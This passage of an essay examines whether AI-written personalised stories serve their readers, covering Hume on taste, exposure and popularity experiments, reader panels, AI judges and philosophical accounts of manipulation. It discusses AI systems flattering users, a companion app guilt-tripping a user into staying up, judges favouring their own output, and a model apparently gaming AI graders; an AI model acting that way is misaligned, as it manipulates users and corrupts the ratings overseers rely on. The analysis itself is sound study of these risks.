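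Hume also allows for differences in taste that are nobody's fault, because they come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. A reader's favourite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Readers also differ in whether they prefer comedy or odes, concision or ornament. Hume writes that "we choose our favourite author as we do our friend," and that no standard can decide between such preferences. If the nurse likes slow stories about the sea and her sister finds them dull, neither has made a mistake.

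Together, these passages suggest a version of the first premise that is much easier to defend, namely that the story is good for the nurse if she would like it when fit to judge. This version still takes her temperament into account but discounts reactions distorted by a temporary condition such as a fever.

Hume's fit state for judging is serene and fully attentive, and considered judgement as defined here requires something similar. But the nurse wanted a story for the end of a late shift, so testing it on her on a Sunday afternoon, when she is alert and holding a pencil, would be testing it under the wrong conditions. The request seems to determine part of what counts as suitable conditions, and here they include being tired. Tiredness may also make her more susceptible to flattery, so the state in which she ought to enjoy the story may be a poor one for rating it.

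### Whether a requester can be a bad judge

The accountant can obviously misjudge what is good for her. It is less obvious that the nurse can be wrong about the story, because if her liking it makes it good, she may seem unable to misjudge it.

Hume argued that a stubborn critic must conclude the fault is his own once he is shown that a principle of art he accepts in other cases applies to the work in front of him. The same argument works with the nurse's own standards. Suppose the spaniel in her story becomes a terrier on the second page and she doesn't notice. If she minds when someone tells her, she had misjudged the story by those standards, but if she doesn't mind, there was no mistake to correct. So she can be a bad judge of a story made only for her without anyone else's taste overruling hers.

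This test has its own weakness, because telling her can also influence her. A persuasive enough critic could make the terrier bother her when she would otherwise have been right not to care.

Comparison raises a harder problem, because it can change the requester's taste. Hume says that a crude ballad sounds harsh only to someone who knows better ones. If the nurse read two hundred excellent sea stories, the lighthouse story might then disappoint her. On Hume's view, she would have become a better judge and learned something about the story. But she would also have become a different reader, and the story was meant for her as she was before. Hume thought that delicate taste in the arts was always worth having, though he admitted that a delicate palate can be a nuisance at dinner. It seems doubtful that such taste is worth having for someone who only wants to fall asleep. Calling the change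 in the nurse an improvement also assumes some standard other than her own reactions, which were supposed to be the standard.

### Changing the count beside a song

How much this matters depends partly on how easily people's liking for a work can change while the work stays the same. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), on a music website they built. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars, and download the ones they wanted. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of songs and bands. In the other, they entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw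 how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

The researchers ran this twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, and then with the songs in the eight worlds listed in a column, most downloaded first. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 as one song gets all of them. It rose from 0.25 in the independent condition to an average of 0.35 in the worlds of the first experiment, and from 0.20 to 0.51 in the second. Success also became harder to predict. In the second experiment, where the average song got about 2.1% of the downloads, a song's share differed by an average of about 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, compared with about 0.4 points between two groups of independent listeners.

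Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition, where listeners didn't know what others had chosen. This definition of quality is response-dependent, and not knowing others' choices is its suitable condition. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, and argue that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In their simulation, each song has a fixed chance of being downloaded once someone has heard it, and the counts and screen positions change only what people try. The simulated Gini coefficients were 0.40 and 0.52, against 0.35 and 0.51 in the real worlds. A good fit doesn't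 prove that the counts never changed how much anyone liked a song, but it shows that the results can be explained without such a change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about downloads, a kind of continued use, than about pleasure.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested false counts by inverting the popularity ranking of songs for 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, though not for the market as a whole. Ratings can also change when the thing rated stays the same. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments, some of which began with a random vote up or down. A random vote up led to more votes up, while comments given a random vote down received more votes of both kinds and ended up roughly where they would have been anyway.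 These results suggest that if a chatbot told the nurse that other readers had loved a story, she would be more likely to open it and perhaps to rate it well, but they don't show that she would enjoy it more.

### Showing people the same pictures again

Research on the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, is more directly about liking. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, Cutting (2003) paired Impressionist paintings by the same artist and of similar subjects, and counted how often each appeared in Cornell University's library books. Adults tended to prefer the painting that appeared more often, but children did not.

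Cutting then tried to reverse the preference. Over 21 lectures he showed students 51 pairs of pictures, one picture at a time, for about two seconds each and without comment. They saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the better-known one once. Afterwards 116 students chose the picture they liked better from each pair. They picked the better-known one 48% of the time, compared with 57% in a group that took the test two years earlier without the classroom showings. The nine-point shift was modest, but it went the same way in 41 of the 51 pairs. Cutting argued that if the students had been judging only quality, a few extra glimpses should not have changed their choices.

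But all of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether exposure would also make people like paintings that critics despise. It used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, and, for comparison, little-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others, then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. The universities' announcements of the study conflict on Millais. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports no significant change in liking, while the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that liking rose.

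Meskin and colleagues take this to show that the effect of repeated exposure depends on how good the work is. A drinker may not notice what is wrong with a badly made ale at the first sip, but the faults are plain after a few drinks, and viewers may come to notice the faults in Kinkade's colours in the same way. Hume made the same point about florid beauty, though without ratings. If they are right, people sometimes come to like a work more or less because they have discovered something about it.

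Cutting replies in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that one painter cannot stand for all bad art, and that the study needed at least two bad artists and two good ones, with matching results within each pair. He is right, and the result could easily be about Kinkade's style rather than bad art in general. Cutting also says that he never denied that quality matters, and that he just had no idea how to measure it. The exposure effect itself is not entirely dependable either. *The Psychologist* reports a series of experiments with photographs of faces that found substantial evidence against it.

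Nanay raises two further doubts in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*. The first is that participants in these studies often answered in under a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting before he trusted his judgement of it. The critic Clement Greenberg, however, judged at first glance. Nanay thinks both men are extreme, and that a first impression is at least relevant to a considered judgement. The second doubt applies directly to the nurse. The art experiments repeated the *same* pictures, and liking one Sisley more after seeing it four times is no evidence about other Sisleys. The soup stories shared a plot, but each one was new. Cutting cites an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons in which liking spread, less strongly, to unseen examples of the same type, but that experiment is quite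 different from six months of fiction.

Meskin and colleagues have also proposed a rough test of whether art is bad, in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013). With repeated exposure, people should come to like bad works less and other works more. The researchers had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as a source of bad pictures for a later experiment, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings. That is an odd way to choose materials, because if researchers discard every supposedly bad painting that people like more with exposure, they will never find one in an experiment. The soup stories, which the nurse came to like, would pass the same test. Someone who still thinks the stories are bad needs a reason other than how her liking changed, and for the Kinkades that reason came from critics.

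## How far other readers can stand in for the requester

Someone who doubts the soup stories could ask other people for a second opinion. A *reader panel* is a group of people, or of models imitating them, who judge a piece of work in the requester's place. For example, the company might ask fifty strangers to rate the lighthouse story.

These readers are useful because the system has had no chance to influence them. The nurse reads the compliment about her unusually good ear before she rates her story. The strangers either never see the compliment or see it addressed to somebody else, so it should have little effect on their ratings. They also haven't spent six months on storms and soup. Of the three ways her rating rose from 6 to 8, only the better ending should also impress the strangers. For this to work, the panel's members have to be new to the system's habits and judge separately,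 because people who can see others' choices may follow them, as the visitors to the music website did.

Some of the strangers are bored by lighthouses, and some don't care what happens to the dog. How useful their opinions are to the nurse depends on how similar people's tastes are.

### Dividing liking into shared and private taste

If a hundred people rate the same hundred pictures, their ratings will differ for several reasons. Some pictures get higher ratings from nearly everyone. Some people give high marks to everything, and some love a particular picture that others are indifferent to. The ratings also vary by accident, such as when a rater's finger slips or they are in a bad mood.

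A single round of ratings cannot separate private taste from accident. If one woman gives a seascape 6 and everyone else gives it 3, she may love seascapes or she may have pressed the wrong key. If she gives it 6 again a week later, taste is the likelier explanation. The psychologist Hönekopp therefore had people rate everything twice, and divided the variance (the usual statistical measure of spread) into parts. Write V_S for the variance between pictures that all raters share, and V_JS for the variance that depends on which judge meets which picture, and that recurs the second time. The *beholder index* is then

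b = V_JS / (V_JS + V_S).

The index is 0 if all stable taste is shared and 1 if all of it is private. A second version also counts differences in how generously raters score overall as private taste, for those who think that a person who gives high marks actually enjoys everything more.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to 95 young women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale and did so again a week later. About half of them rated by their own taste, with these results:

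| Source of variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between pictures that the women shared | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Likings peculiar to one woman | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| General generosity | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Variation that did not repeat | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Shared taste made up about a quarter of stable taste in abstract paintings and nearly two thirds in faces. Hönekopp's figure for faces was about half.

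These proportions depend on the pictures as well as on the people. Leder and colleagues chose pictures that a pilot group had liked to very different degrees, because similar pictures can make private taste look larger than it is. Sixteen drafts from one model for one request are probably more alike than those pictures, so a panel would have less to agree about. Abstract painting is also likely to be an extreme case, since viewers agree more about pictures of recognisable things. Stories also contain recognisable things, so taste in stories may be less private than taste in abstract paintings, but that is a guess.

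*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) gives a much lower estimate of shared taste. Brielmann and Pelli asked 757 people how beautiful they found everyday photographs, and asked 59 more to rate some of the photographs twice. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to variation that did not repeat. They got these percentages by squaring correlations, which seems to be a mistake for this purpose. If a rating is the sum of a shared part, a private part and noise, two people's ratings have only the shared part in common, so the correlation between them already equals that part's share of the variance, and squaring it makes shared taste look smaller. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.40 on average. The squared correlation between a person's two rounds was 0.77, so the unsquared correlation was about 0.88. On Hönekopp's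 reasoning, shared taste would be about 0.40/0.88 of stable taste, or nearly half.

*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) reports that earlier studies commonly found that individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements. Half is a reasonable working figure, though the actual share could be well above or below it.

### The best a panel could do

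These proportions limit how well any panel can predict one person's taste. Suppose a person's stable liking for a work is L = S + P, where S is the shared part and P the private part. Let *s* be the share of the variance in L that comes from S. If different people's private tastes are unrelated, they cancel out when averaged, so the average of a very large panel is S. The correlation between S and L is √s.

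If *s* is one half, the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. If *s* is one fifth, it is about 0.45.

A more intuitive measure is how often the panel's favourite of two works is also the requester's. If likings follow a normal distribution and the panel's likings have correlation ρ with the requester's, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For a panel of *n* readers who each report their stable liking without error, the correlation is s / √(s + (1 − s)/n). The table gives the resulting chance of picking the requester's favourite. Guessing would give 50%.

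| Shared part of stable taste | Correlation, very large panel | One reader | Ten readers | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.45 | 56% | 62% | 65% |
| About a quarter (abstract art, Leder and colleagues) | 0.51 | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| One half | 0.71 | 67% | 74% | 75% |
| Nearly two thirds (faces, Leder and colleagues) | 0.80 | 72% | 78% | 79% |

Ten readers predict the requester's judgment almost as well as ten thousand. A company that recruits more readers learns more precisely what people in general like, but not how the requester's taste differs from theirs.

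The percentages in the table apply to two works picked at random from a varied collection. If one draft is gibberish, the panel will choose the one the nurse prefers nearly every time, but if both are competent and similar, its accuracy may be lower than the table shows.

A panel's average ratings can be reliable and still be a poor guide to one person's taste. In the study by Leder and colleagues, any two women agreed only weakly about the paintings, with correlations of about 0.2. But Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a group's reliability, was 0.92 out of a possible 1, because the average of nearly fifty raters is stable even when they agree weakly. A second panel would have ranked the paintings in much the same order, but that order would still have been a poor guide to what any one of the women liked.

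Perhaps panel members could set their own taste aside and judge on the nurse's behalf. The other half of the women in this study similarly rated the pictures as they thought other people would. Their average ratings correlated with those of the own-taste group at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract paintings. They were guessing the taste of people in general, though, with no specific information about them. A reader who knows something about the nurse, such as that the nurse once had a spaniel, might do better.

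### People whom the average does not fit

An average can also hide how much a panel disagrees. Pombo and colleagues assembled two sets of four pictures, all with average beauty ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. In one set (a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house), ratings clustered in the middle. In the other (a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef), they spread far more widely, with many people at each end. A company that looked only at averages would consider the terrier and the farm equally good choices for a stranger, although the stranger's reaction to the terrier is much harder to predict. A panel's report is therefore more useful if it includes the spread of ratings.

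Average ratings are least useful to people whose preferences are opposite to the group's. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to find out whether people prefer the same end of a scale and differ only in how much they care about it, or whether some prefer the opposite end. Ratings of faces fitted the first pattern, but ratings of artworks did not. Among 553 people who rated paintings, preferences ranged continuously from figurative to abstract, and 28% of the raters fell on the opposite side from the group as a whole. A system that used the group's average to improve a picture for one of these raters could easily make it worse for them.

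The 28% figure may not hold for art lovers in general. On a stricter test, which counts only people whose preferences run against the group's overall, 9.6% of these raters qualified, compared with 3.1% of 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works.

People agreed less about jokes than about anything else in the datasets. When 11,067 people rated 150 jokes, the group's average correlated at only 0.34 with an individual's ratings. By the formula above, the average would pick the joke a particular person finds funnier about 61% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the person's own ratings, so the figure for stable taste would be somewhat higher.

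Higashi also shows how much a record of the person's own taste adds. For the 553 art raters, the group average correlated at about 0.44 with an individual's ratings. A model that had also seen 100 of that person's ratings reached about 0.58, which means it could pick the work the person preferred out of two 70% of the time, up from 64%. Twenty ratings gave most of the gain. For faces, where taste is more widely shared, twenty ratings raised the correlation only from 0.59 to 0.62. It seems that a company that has ten panel members and knows something about the nurse should spend any extra money on learning more about the nurse rather than on adding panel members.

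Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Personal Salience*, predicted which sentences a person would highlight on a web page, using data from Glasp, their company's highlighting tool. They scored each method by how near the top it ranked the sentences the person had highlighted. Random guessing scored 0.11, the person's past highlights 0.17, and other readers' highlights on the same page 0.32. But when they limited the choice to passages that at least one reader had highlighted, the person's past highlights scored 0.40 and other readers' highlights 0.16, slightly worse than guessing among those passages.

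Marking a passage isn't the same as enjoying it, and the other readers had the advantage of seeing the page. Still, the results suggest that a panel could sensibly discard the drafts hardly anyone would want. The nurse could then choose among the rest, or the choice could be based on a record of her taste.

### Who sits on the panel

With stories, the choice of readers can reverse the verdict. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets in which 101 readers judged 1,471 short texts by people and by AI. They report how often the readers in four of them preferred the AI's text:

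| Readers | What they compared | Preferred the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers and by a small model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by writing students and by 12 models | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* stories and stories by three chatbot models | 2% |

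The experts compared the models with a well-known novelist and with *The New Yorker*, while the business students compared a model with ordinary writers, so the table doesn't prove that only experts dislike AI writing. The models are also several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what today's models can write.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that readers differ. Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and trained a small model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from them. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave weight to sentence structure, rich vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and changes in emotional tone. The literature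 students were split between the two. They did not use information about expertise to form the groups, so the match between the groups and expertise is some reason to believe that the groups are real.

The usual case for preferring experts is that they agree with one another. In *consensual assessment*, a method Teresa Amabile described in 1982, suitable judges rate creative work independently, and psychologists treat their agreement as evidence that they are judging something real. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites her finding that expert writers agree closely when they rank poems and prose. It also notes that creative writing courses assign very similar reading lists, and takes this as a sign that tastes converge on good work. But the shared reading could equally explain the agreement, because people who studied the same books may have learned the same preferences.

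Experts also agree less about details than the published scores suggest. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark phrases in short passages of fiction, some of it written by AI, as novel or not, and as fitting their context or not. The agreement score for novelty was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what coin-tossing would give, which means about 89% of paired judgements matched. However, the writers called only 7% of phrases novel, and if each had picked 7% at random, about 87% of their judgements would still have matched. The writers therefore mostly agreed on which phrases were ordinary, and seem to have agreed only a little more than chance on which were novel.

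Experts can still help the nurse. A critic would probably notice before she did that the spaniel has turned into a terrier. But she asked for a story to fall asleep to, and a reader who values surprising changes in emotional tone may well mark it down for the calm she wanted. Hume required even his ideal judges to put themselves in the audience's place.

### What readers reward but cannot put into words

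A written list of criteria would be cheaper than a panel, and a model could apply it to every draft. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to find out how much such lists leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, jokes, mathematics and software, together with records of which ones people had rewarded with votes, prizes or acceptance. They describe preference for a text X as a sum:

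P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X).

V is the part of people's shared preference that a program can check, A is the part they can state as a criterion for a model to apply, and T is the rest. The last term, ε, is noise and personal preference.

To measure these parts, the researchers compared three kinds of predictor. One used only programs, another used programs and written criteria, and the third was a language model trained directly on the texts and rewards. They searched for criteria until new ones stopped helping, then estimated how much any undiscovered ones could add. They also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day someone posted a story.

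For stories on a Reddit forum where people write to prompts, the written criteria distinguished a popular story from an unpopular one about 67% of the time, and the fully trained model did so about 79% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the criteria captured 17 of the 29 points above chance, or about 57% of the predictable preference. There was no such gap for expert best-of lists. The gaps were largest in creative writing and academic peer review, where the criteria missed between 34% and 39% of the predictable preference across tasks.

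The missing part affects which story wins. When picking a favourite from a set of stories, the predictor with written criteria tended to choose stories with rising action, a clear payoff and plenty of dialogue, while the fully trained model tended to choose ones with rhythm, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. When the two disagreed about real stories on the forum, the readers' favourite matched the fully trained model's choice about 1.5 times as often as it matched the other's. A company that replaced its panel with a checklist would therefore lose some of what the panel knows.

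Surprisingly, criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit. This is still compatible with Higashi's result. People seem able to state most of their shared taste in jokes, but that shared taste is only a small part of what makes any one person laugh.

For a bedtime story, the most important term is ε. Spangher and colleagues are studying shared preference, so they reasonably leave personal preference in with the noise. As a result, ε includes both the nurse's lasting fondness for spaniels and a stranger's accidental click. V, A and T cover only the taste she shares with other readers, so predicting all three perfectly would still not explain why she wanted this story.

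### Models in the readers' chairs

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models as judges. Fein and colleagues built LitBench to test how well models do this. It consists of 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from the same Reddit forum, and the model has to pick the story in each pair that got more votes. The researchers required at least ten votes for every story and a clear difference in votes within each pair. They chose pairs where the winner was posted later, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer, and balanced the pairs so that the longer story did not usually win.

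The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models trained on nearly 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%. Agreement with a single requester would be lower. By the formula used above, a judge that picks the crowd's favourite of two works 78% of the time has a correlation of about 0.77 with shared taste. Multiplying this by √s, where s is the shared fraction of stable taste, gives the judge's correlation with one requester's taste. If half of stable taste is shared, the judge would pick the requester's favourite about 68% of the time, and if a fifth is shared, about 61%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal votes.

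A further experiment came closer to testing this directly. The researchers generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, had their trained model pick the best and worst, and showed the pairs to 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the model's favourite 57% of the time and its least favourite 41% of the time. Claude's choices did no better than chance. So getting the model's favourite of 64 drafts instead of its least favourite was only a modest improvement for an individual reader. This may be partly because stories by the same model for the same prompt don't differ much.

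Results on other tests are worse. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the M-A-P research group, presents 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, in English or Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models chose the better text 52.7% of the time and general-purpose models 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding, but that figure is one model's score in English. The three such models it tested scored between 50.3% and 81.8% across the two languages, with an average of about 65%. On LitBench, writing out reasons made the trained judges worse, so it is still unclear whether reasoning helps a model judge fiction.

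*Beyond Correctness* kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better one and the scores differed by at least a point on a four-point scale. A benchmark needs right answers, but this rule excludes many of the pairs on which readers simply differ. A model with a perfect score would have learned the annotators' shared taste, but the nurse would still know very little about how well it could choose for her. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher, but they would still be limited in how well they could choose for her unless they also knew something about her.

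Models used as readers also tend to favor text like their own. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Those were research tasks, and the bias may be weaker for fiction. Spangher and colleagues saw no sign of it in their creative-writing comparison, but on mathematical questions their trained model rated answers from its own model family more highly. Whatever its size, the bias undermines the main advantage of a panel, because fifty copies of the model that wrote a story don't give fifty independent opinions of it.

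A panel also loses its independence once a system learns to please it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but a company that rewards a system for a human panel's ratings gives it an incentive to influence the panel, just as chatbots already have an incentive to influence the raters who train them.

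### When only the requester likes it

Suppose the panel is as good as it can be, with members who are new to the system and judge separately, and whose ratings aren't used to train it. The nurse gives tonight's story a 9 and the panel gives it a 5. The company learns that the story pleases her far more than it pleases other people and might be worth a closer look, which it could not have learned from her ratings alone.

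But a gap like that is common even when nothing is wrong. If half of stable taste is shared, the nurse will like about 8% of works at least a standard deviation more than a perfect panel would predict, simply because she has tastes of her own. If a fifth is shared, the figure is about 13%. These percentages assume that nobody chose the works with her in mind. A system that knows about her spaniel, her love of the sea and her dislike of cliffhangers will produce such gaps much more often, and it should, since she asked for a story that suits her. This measure therefore makes better-tailored stories look more suspicious.

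A company that withheld every story the panel disliked would therefore remove some flattery, but also much of what made the service worth using. A developer who let outside judges veto training examples would have the same problem. The rule would also miss any trick that works on everybody, because the panel's rating would rise with the requester's, leaving no gap to notice.

The company could look for the cause of the gap by removing details from the story. If it removes the compliment about her good ear and her rating drops from 9 to 6, the compliment accounted for three points. But removing the spaniel asleep by the stove might cause the same drop, and neither detail would affect the strangers. Most people would say that the spaniel belongs in her story and that the compliment is a cheat, but they would need some idea of which influences on a reader are legitimate, because the ratings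 for the two are identical.

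## What makes an influence manipulative

If manipulation is defined as wrongful influence, calling the compliment manipulative only says that it is wrong, without explaining why it is a cheat and the spaniel isn't. The philosopher Robert Noggle notes in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that most philosophers avoid such definitions. They look for some other feature that identifies manipulation, and ask separately when and why it is wrong.

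Four cases will help in comparing their answers:

- **The horror story.** The accountant asks for a story that will frighten her, and it does.
- **The grief story.** The widower asks for a sea adventure. The system has a record that his late wife hummed while she cooked, and it gives the ship's captain a dead wife who did the same. He didn't ask for this, and it makes him cry.
- **The praised poem.** The nurse asks for a poem and gets an average one, with a note that only a reader as sensitive as she is will feel the force of the last line.
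- **The sulk.** At ten o'clock the widower tells his companion app that he is going to bed. It replies, "Fine. I thought we were having a nice evening."

Most people would probably say that the praised poem and the sulk are manipulative and that the horror story is not. They may well disagree about the grief story.

### Getting round a person's reason

One old idea is that persuasion gives people reasons to think about, while manipulation bypasses their thinking. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without knowing why, though such messages probably don't work as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition covers very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including charm, nagging and guilt trips, and none of them bypasses thought entirely. The same is true of the four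 cases, since even the widower can think about the hurt reply, and probably does.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence on people's decisions as manipulative. This covers far too much, including a graphic picture of what smoking does, an appeal to imagine being in someone else's place, and a clean shirt at a job interview. Under this version the horror story is also manipulative, since no argument made the accountant afraid. A defender could treat feelings as part of reason, but would then have to say which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which was the original question.

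More recent versions say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning *worse*. Massimo Renzo, for example, describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This fits the sulk, which may lead the widower to give his need for sleep less weight than it deserves. It is less clear how this applies to fiction, because someone reading a story is mostly not deciding anything. Readers do decide how to rate the story, whether to read on and whether to come back for another, and the note with the poem is aimed at one of those decisions.

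### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand the decision, and people who find out later feel played.

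The definition works best when a company knows more about people than they suspect. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents. According to the documents, the company could detect when teenagers felt defeated or useless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. An advertiser who did would be exploiting a weakness the teenagers didn't know they had revealed.

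Similarly, the widower may notice the humming in the grief story, but he may not realise that the system included it because it was likely to move him. The accountant, by contrast, knows her story is meant to be frightening and could reread it to work out most of how it frightened her.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father openly keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. The sulk is also open, since it works only if the widower notices it.

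Susser and colleagues answer that overt guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to hide the influence, and that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the widower can know exactly why the reply makes him feel bad and stay up anyway.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Victims who fail to notice might then seem partly to blame, and governments might teach the public to be more alert when they should restrain the manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the guilt-trip example. A theft fails if a man catches the pickpocket's hand in his coat, but that doesn't mean people who notice nothing are at fault. Susser and colleagues can reply that a ploy the victim detects was still attempted manipulation, which can also be wrong.

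### Trickery and pressure

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery that includes more than lies. On this account, manipulating people means trying to make them believe something false, feel an emotion unsuited to the situation, or dwell on something that hardly matters to their choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

The account explains the case of the praised poem well. If the nurse is no more sensitive than most readers, the note gives her a false belief about herself. If she is unusually sensitive, the note is true, but it draws her attention to herself while she is deciding what she thinks of the poem.

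The horror story needs more care because the accountant fears something that does not exist. Her fear suits the events of the story, though it would be misplaced in ordinary life, and she never believes those events happened. The grief story is hard to fault for the same reason, since sorrow suits both the captain's loss and the widower's own. Perhaps the widower's mistake is crediting the writing with a feeling that came mostly from his memories.

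It is also unclear whose standard determines what counts as going wrong. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own, just as a statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. Others prefer an objective standard. The manipulator's own standard is difficult to apply to a language model, which may have no view about whether the nurse's pride suits the occasion.

Pressure is the usual counterexample to the trickery account. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who is a terrible cook and tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. She could eat it without believing anything false or feeling anything unsuitable.

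Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will otherwise be upset with him. Sulking to get one's way is on the encyclopedia's list of ten tactics, so the companion's reply is a standard case. The praised poem also involves a little pressure, because the nurse has to give up the compliment if she dislikes the last line. But many lies put no pressure on anyone, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

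Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure gives the expected answers for the horror story, the poem and the sulk, but it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement. This describes the widower well if he thinks he ought to sleep but stays up until two. If he instead decides that a friendly goodnight is worth ten more minutes, he may have made no mistake, even though the sulk is the same.

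### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account is about how the manipulator chooses a method. In *(Online) Manipulation* he gives two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness, but changed the word to indifference because manipulators often plan very carefully. His best example, which *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) takes from Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win. Nothing is wrong with the beliefs the voters form, so the trickery account has trouble explaining why she seems manipulative. Klenk's explanation is that she would have used any other method that worked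 better.

An influence can reveal reasons without making an argument. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this if it helps people recognise and respond to reasons they have. A story could presumably do the same. When the missing boat comes home, the nurse has a reason to feel relieved.

The account also applies to systems that may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. It could end up using methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Klenk counts a system as manipulative if it has the *function* of affecting people and revealing reasons to them does not explain how it does so. His main example is a recommender that selects videos to keep people watching.

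A system that optimises ratings fits this description closely. Suppose it writes sixteen drafts for the nurse, and the reward model predicts a rating of 8.1 for one with a better ending and 8.0 for one with a compliment. The system gives her the draft with the better ending, but it would have given her the one with the compliment if that draft's predicted rating had been 8.2. Reasons to like the story affect the choice only by raising the predicted rating, just as good arguments matter to the politician only so far as they win votes.

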